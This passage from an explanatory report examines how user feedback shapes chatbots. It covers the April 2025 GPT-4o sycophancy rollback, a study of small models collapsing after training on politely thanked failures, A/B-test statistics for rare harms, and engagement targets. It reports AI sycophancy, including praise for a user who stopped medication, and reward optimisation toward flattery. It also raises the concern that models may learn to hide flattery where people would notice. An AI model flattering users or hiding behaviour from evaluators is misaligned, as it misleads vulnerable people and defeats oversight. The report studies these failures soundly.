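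The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in WildChat users' messages. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety declined over time among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, they estimated that updates reduced variety on all six of their measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant. Updates can also change what people use a model for, and there is no evidence that WildChat users' beliefs influenced the new versions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

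Lock-in differs from model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text written by models. Model collapse can happen without users, and a company can counter it by keeping enough human writing in the training data. Filtering out machine-written text would not help with lock-in, because the data come from people whose beliefs earlier chatbots have influenced.

### Learning every night from polite users

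A loop can also go wrong when users' beliefs and tastes stay the same. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. This setup is closer to model collapse, because the models trained on their own output, but in many runs users' reactions determined which output was kept. The study covered 127 runs of up to a year, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

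Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started with an average score of about 13 out of 100. Results depended heavily on the judge:

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year, in a single run |
| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
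| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate model that read reactions | 23: two runs at 55 and 57, three at 0 to 3 | Not tested |
| An improved version that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict | 45: four runs at 53 to 60, one at 0 | 15 after 60 days |

In each of the three runs that collapsed, the first night's training included one to three failed attempts that users had answered politely. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The separate judge gave this reaction its top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. It then failed more often, which produced more failures to learn from.

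The improved judge misclassified 1.0% of such give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 using the true outcome. The four surviving runs declined after two weeks for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, although few of their lessons were failures.

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons correlated with the final score at −0.81. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures. The correlation was weaker, at −0.61, without the runs judged by the true outcome.

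The first night is a fairer test because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never accepted a lesson.

Kongsilp then tried a customer-service test in which customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done its job. The improved judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which customers had sincerely thanked the agent. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. As in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, users couldn't see the outcome, but here the model didn't have to lie to earn their thanks. Reading reactions more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the customers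 didn't know whether the agent had succeeded.

The customer-service result needs some caution, because the larger model also fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. One reason for the decline may be that about three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, and performance on other tasks fell.

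All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop shoppers. The improved judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers reply, so its success with those shoppers was not an independent test. The models that learned from true outcomes, unlike the others, didn't get a second try after failures. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, tested only in customer service, is still far smaller than commercial chatbots, and larger models may be better at judging their own work. One polite customer is unlikely to make a model trained on millions of conversations collapse, but a larger sample doesn't help if customers regularly thank the chatbot for failures they can't see.

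## April 2025: the GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and released it because people in an A/B test liked it, so user feedback contributed to the failure at both stages. The feedback came from real people rather than simulated users like those in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

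### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout and announces it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as it should, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
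| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer explanation |

Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results. The release note, which BGR reprinted, mentioned science and mathematics, saving memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not mention training on user feedback.

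Users soon began posting screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. When one user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). A third asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

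These examples show what the model could do, but not how often. People share the most extreme answers, and some users were baiting the chatbot or pretending to be deluded. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, gives a milder example from ordinary work. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, and ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She admits that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading such an answer may not have had that doubt yet.

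### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its short explanation of 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to its more detailed post of 2 May, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. The April update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data.

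Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not explain what the primary reward measures.

Invented numbers show how such a combination can go wrong. Suppose the total reward for an answer *y* is a weighted average of the primary reward and the user reward, and *w* is the weight on users:

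$$R(y) = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}}(y) + w\,R_{\text{user}}(y)$$

An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and a flattering one scores 0.4. Users prefer flattery, so on the user reward the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on the user reward, the flattering answer has the higher total when 0.4*w* exceeds 0.6(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.6.

Now suppose that other changes halve the gap in the primary reward, so that it gives the flattering answer 0.7 instead of 0.4. The flattering answer then comes out ahead once *w* passes 0.43. With *w* at 0.5, neither change is enough to put flattery ahead, but the two together are:

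| Changes made | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering share after training | Average user reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| User reward added (*w* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 27% | 0.61 |
| Primary gap halved (*w* = 0) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.80 | 62% | 0.75 |

The last two columns assume full optimization with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that gives both answers equally often. Flattery becomes common well before it has the higher total, because optimization favors the honest answer less strongly as its lead shrinks. The average user reward also rises with every step toward flattery, so a company that judged these four models by users' ratings would pick the worst one.

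Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers from OpenAI's description that the company trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings from single answers, much as Meta did. He thinks this reward model was too easy to over-optimize, since reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise. Lambert also cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as is the case with every thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

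How strongly people favor agreement seems to depend on the setting. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 28% of comparisons and less in 20%. In judgments from annotators in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favored the answer that agreed more by 23 percentage points, while the annotators slightly favored the one that agreed less. ChatGPT's users probably resemble the Arena voters more than the annotators, but neither dataset contains thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a commercial chatbot.

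### Good test results and a bad feeling

OpenAI's tests of the finished model generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had already listed it as something to avoid in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked overall progress. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but release testing did not yet include their work.

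The A/B test results also looked good, but the test relied on the same kind of user feedback as the new reward. It could hardly provide the independent check that Meta got from its live test of version 12.

The only warning came from staff who tried the model themselves. Some found its behavior slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the update's good metrics. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

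Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, A/B tests showed that users preferred the answers of one version, which the company came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

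By the time of the update, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had joined the company to help develop products it could sell. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among staff who cared more about research.

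The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, stated in its post that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the team named the problem before the release, OpenAI overruled a much clearer warning than its post suggests.

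After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the model that the test users had liked. The Times does not explain the difference, but an average rating can be favorable even when a minority strongly objects. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations. Once screenshots circulated, users could see that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too, so the compliment meant less.

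According to the Times, the teams that work on ChatGPT met on Monday and examined what had gone into HH. They concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The Times account supports OpenAI's published explanation but isn't independent evidence, because both rely on the company's own investigation.

### Back to GG, which also flattered

OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced" behavior. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that model was GG, a version released in late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people that spring and summer, when some users' conversations with ChatGPT coincided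 with mental health crises.

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates it to November 2024. The Times account fits better with OpenAI's statement that it restored the previous version, because the company had updated the model in late March. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, recorded that update on 27 March, when OpenAI advertised better instruction-following, improved intuition and fewer emojis.

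If OpenAI first added the thumbs reward in April, that reward can explain why HH was worse than GG, but not why GG already flattered people.

### Feedback, system prompt or memory?

Many people first blamed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a chatbot with each conversation. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update's original system prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies from before and after the fix. An instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" had been replaced with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

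OpenAI later said that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, although this comparison had made it seem so, and other observers reported that the phrase had been there much longer. The new instructions were a temporary measure while OpenAI replaced the model, a step it could have skipped if the wording had been the main problem. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior at OpenAI, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

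The evidence that memory contributed is weaker. OpenAI's release note mentioned a change to when the model saved memories, and the company acknowledged that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later research makes an effect plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. They did not test the April update, so their study can't show how much memory contributed to its sycophancy.

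Some people believed that OpenAI had wanted a flattering chatbot and retreated only because of the reaction. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said ChatGPT's developers had trained it to flatter because users were extremely sensitive to honest descriptions of their personality. Such a policy could help explain the episode. Lambert instead considers it a training and testing error, and reports that the people who train model behavior at leading companies are not thinking about user retention.

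Lambert may be right about the trainers. But when OpenAI chose among its candidates, users were more likely to return to HH daily, and selecting versions by such a metric also optimizes for it.

The thumbs reward is the best-supported explanation for the difference between GG and HH. OpenAI named it, the internal investigation reported by the Times reached a similar conclusion, and the mechanism is well understood. It is less clear how new this use of feedback was. In its April post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it already used to teach its models. But Willison was surprised to learn in May that they had apparently not been used as a reward this way before. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, so users' preferences may already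 have been pushing the model toward flattery before April.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gave the thumbs reward, how it turned clicks into scores, or how it changed the use of memory and recent data. It also has not published the size of the A/B test, the differences between the versions, or how GG and HH scored on a test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that the company had provided only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

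The most useful missing result is a comparison of HH with versions that each leave out one of the changes. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its release tests did not measure sycophancy, so a change could have made the model more sycophantic and still looked beneficial.

More may become public through legal proceedings. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

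### The changes OpenAI promised

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction
- adjust training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
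- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- offer users more control over the chatbot's personality, and explore ways to gather broader, "democratic" feedback on its default behavior
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

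Most of these promises concern testing and release, and making them does not mean OpenAI kept them. It has at least announced some small changes, such as a May 2026 update to the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant, listed in its release notes.

Only the promise about long-term satisfaction directly addresses how feedback enters training, and OpenAI did not define "long-term satisfaction." Daily return visits would not be enough to measure it, because they favored HH. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It still considered them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

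Tests for sycophancy may also miss the kind that people don't notice. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when people would notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote on X that week that people were talking about GPT-4o's flattery because the model was so bad at it.

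## A/B tests and usage metrics in release decisions after the rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test favored HH, the flattering version that the company released and then withdrew. The test probably worked as designed, measuring how a new version changes the average user's behavior while the test runs. OpenAI later acknowledged that its tests had lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

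### What the average leaves out

Meta's live tests ran for seven days, which is long enough to see whether people send more messages. But someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may need months to find out whether the advice was good. At Bing, the effects of one bad version lasted for three months after the test ended.

Short tests also give too much weight to first impressions. People may enjoy a warmer chatbot for a few days and then tire of the compliments, which researchers call a novelty effect. The opposite also happens when people used to one style dislike any change at first. A company can check for both effects by keeping a small group on the old version for months after the release, but most users will already have the new version by the time the results are in.

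Harm to a small group can disappear in the average. If a share *p* of users are harmed, the test estimates

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,g + p\,h$$

where *g* is the average change for most users and *h* is the average change for the harmed group. Suppose an update leads 99.93% of users to come back 0.01 days more per week, while the other 0.07%, who had used the chatbot every day, quit altogether. The average changes by 0.9993 × 0.01 − 0.0007 × 7, or about +0.005 days, so the update looks like a success. The real result could look even better, because some people in trouble use a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users in the spring and summer of 2025 who came back daily, for many hours a day, while ChatGPT agreed with their delusions.

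The company also has to record the outcome. That spring, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Without records of those signs, an A/B test of any size would have missed an increase in them.

### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some of these people would have had symptoms anyway. An A/B test could show whether one version makes such signs more common than another, if it is large enough. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

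$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

- *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of affected users with the old and new versions.
- *z*<sub>0.975</sub> is 1.96. It sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the versions were equally harmful, 5% of tests would still report a difference.
- *z*<sub>0.80</sub> is 0.84. It sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

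To detect a 10% rise, from 0.07% to 0.077%, each group needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.001469}{0.00007^2} \approx 2.35 \text{ million}$$

With groups of that size, the company would expect about 1,650 affected people in one and 1,810 in the other. The requirement changes a great deal with the outcome:

| Outcome | Old version | New version | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users active on a given day | 50% | 50.5% | 157,000 |
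| Rare harm rises by 10% | 0.07% | 0.077% | 2.35 million |
| Rare harm doubles | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Rare harm rises by 10%, but the detector also flags 0.1% of unaffected users | 0.17% | 0.177% | 5.6 million |

A test with 157,000 people per group would usually detect a 1% gain in daily use, but it would have only an 11% chance of detecting a 10% rise in the rare harm. A company that chooses its test size to detect changes in usage will therefore tend to see the benefits of an update and miss this kind of harm.

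OpenAI could run a test with two groups of 2.35 million users, since together they make up only 0.6% of its 800 million weekly users, but a company with a million users could not. A test needs fewer users if it counts something more common that may lead to harm, such as flattering answers.

### GPT-5 and the protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company graded answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

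The live result is more convincing because it comes from conversations that OpenAI didn't choose. But if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. Users' choices still influenced training through GPT-5's router, a program that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

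Three days before the release, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it judged success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It also wrote that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful, but HH had also done well on daily return.

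Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler tone, and OpenAI had removed the older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

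OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, with phrases such as "Good question". It reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, though Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company hadn't explained how this praise differed from flattery.

In April, OpenAI's most vocal users complained about flattery, and in August many complained about losing the model known for it, though these may have been different people. Neither protest is good evidence of what most users wanted. Part of the anger in August was about the model's sudden removal, and an A/B test of two models' answers doesn't measure that reaction.

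### Targets for daily use

In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

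A usage target gives the people who choose between versions a reason to prefer the one that brings users back. It doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model to raise usage, since the company could also reach the target with faster answers or new features.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report that quotes his memo. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, as an example of what OpenAI should achieve. According to people involved in training, OpenAI had used such signals to train GPT-4o and called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning,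 but did far better than expected on LM Arena. They also increased daily users by what one person called a "wow" bump.

Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and testing. It did not publish how much weight it gives each, so outsiders can't check how much has changed. The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release that month.

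OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who missed its warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The percentage is a weak measure of demand because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If the figure refers to all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.1% is still about 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some of them protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

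OpenAI remained under pressure to grow. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Even so, OpenAI took steps in March 2026 to reduce teaser-style phrasing, according to TechRadar (2026). Such phrasing could raise engagement by hinting at something more if the user keeps going.

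### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 had already shown how a preference leaderboard can mislead. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LM Arena, enough for second place. It disclosed in the fine print that the score belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which it had not released. That version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis.

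LM Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, and they changed their rules. When they added the version that developers could download, it ranked 32nd.

LM Arena's votes came from real people, who may well have preferred the experimental model's answers, but the ranking didn't apply to the released model. It also reflected the preferences of people comparing answers on a website, who have less at stake than someone who relies on a chatbot every day.

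### When live tests and safety tests disagree

A release in August 2026 tested OpenAI's promise to block releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the ChatGPT update, reports on long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out unsafe answers. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the June version of the previous model, a decline OpenAI called statistically significant. The share of answers that violated policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

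OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during "online experimentation". It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

There are reasonable arguments for that decision. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, the new model did about as well as the old one on a separate self-harm test, and it still scored above the May version's 85.2%. But the two results don't necessarily conflict. If only one answer in 10,000 comes from a conversation this difficult, tripling the violations there adds about seven bad answers per million overall, which a live test could easily miss. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its test or the smallest increase it could have detected, so it's hard to tell what the lack of an observed increase means.

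The card has no section on sycophancy, although GPT-5's card included both offline and live-use measurements of it. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. OpenAI based these tests on difficult examples and warned that they don't show how often problems occur in typical use. For some models, including GPT-5.5, OpenAI has separately used de-identified conversations to estimate how often disallowed content would appear in ordinary traffic.

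### What other companies publish

Meta has published the most about how new versions affect usage, in the results for its AI characters. OpenAI has published some live measurements of sycophancy, but most of what outsiders know about its usage targets comes from leaks.

Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before the GPT-4o update. Its 2025 system cards for the Claude 4 models report on the models' behavior, but not on A/B tests with users or usage targets. Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 report benchmark and safety results, but not A/B tests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tells investors how many people use the Gemini app each month, but not whether that number influences which model it releases. Both companies may use A/B tests and usage data internally.

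### Testing the product people use

Outside researchers can't run A/B tests on ChatGPT, so they usually test models through the API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from Princeton University, checked whether testing through the API gives the same results as testing on ChatGPT's website. The audit used API versions that, according to OpenAI's documentation, are meant to let developers evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

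A language model played a user who showed signs of delusion or mania, or who wanted to discuss conspiracies or pseudoscience. The researchers ran 14 such conversations of 20 exchanges each for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both the website and the API. Two research assistants graded every answer for good behavior, such as disagreeing or referring the user to outside help, and bad behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

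GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and it referred users to help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with more bad behavior on the website. ChatGPT adds hidden instructions and may add filters or switch models, but the audit could not determine which of these caused the differences.

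On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5. This result independently supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per answer.

In August 2025, a benchmark using the same prompts recorded about ten times as much bad behavior as good from GPT-5 through the API, but in early October, Kirgis and colleagues found far more good behavior than bad. OpenAI says an update it had launched on 3 October reduced inadequate responses to signs of distress by 65% to 80%. That update may explain the reversal, but the audit didn't test this.

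The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations. The two assistants used as graders agreed only moderately, though the main findings held with either one. The simulated user may not behave like a real one, and the website tests used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of memory.

The audit is still a good reason to test the finished product before release, with its hidden instructions and model switching in place. OpenAI turns off system-level safeguards for the safety tests in its 2026 cards to examine the model's own behavior. But GPT-5 behaved worse on the website than through the API, so it would be risky to assume that the full product can only be safer than the model alone.

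Companies also need to test whole conversations. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when the user's delusions might have become more serious. OpenAI measured sycophancy in its GPT-5 A/B tests using a random sample of single answers, which would not show that difference. OpenAI could automate tests of whole conversations on its own product, whereas the Princeton team had to copy 560 of ChatGPT's answers by hand.

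## Satisfaction now and benefit later: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Even a test of whole conversations can't show whether people are better off weeks later. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a company that wants to help its users can go wrong by watching what they do. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it held salad, but a guest eating chips may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

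### More use, less benefit

In their model, a person on a platform consumes one item after another, such as videos or posts. For a chatbot, an item could be an answer. The person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the model treats the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones. The expected number of items per visit, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

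- *v̄* is the average value of an item while the considered side is still interested.
- *W* is what the person gives up by staying for one more item.
- *q* is the probability that the considered side is still interested after an item.
- *p* is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive side, so that the person goes on to the next one without deciding to.

The first term in each formula covers the time when the person's considered side is interested. The second covers the extra time that impulse adds, which only reduces the benefit of the visit. If the expected benefit is negative, the person doesn't visit.

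Suppose *v̄* is 1.5 and *W* is 1:

| Version of the product | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting than that | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 (the person quits) |

An A/B test that counted items would give the more interesting version and the more tempting one the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only temptation changes, the version that gets the most use gives the person no net benefit. Any further increase in temptation makes the person quit, which would puzzle a company that had seen use rise until then.

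Return visits are a better sign of benefit in this model, because the user's considered side decides whether to visit. But they only show that the expected benefit isn't negative, and someone may return just as regularly for a benefit of 0.1 as for one of 2.5.

If tempting items are also more valuable, use and benefit can rise together up to a point. The model shows that the two can diverge, but measuring how often this happens requires studies of real people.

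### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first long trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

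People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less and depended on it more than people who spent less time with it, even after adjustment for starting levels. The researchers didn't randomize how long people chatted, so having a lonely month may have led some people to chat more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the change of season could explain the drop.

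The differences between the assigned groups were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence was 0.07 lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 lower with the expressive voice. Assigning personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with letting users choose their topics, but lowered dependence by 0.06. These estimates adjust for time spent, which the assignment itself affected, so they are not purely randomized comparisons. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and expressive-voice users averaged 6.2. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

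*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act either warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal.

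In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Early ratings therefore overstated how much people would like a warm chatbot after a month. Moderate warmth was the most appealing, and the warmest version put some people off.

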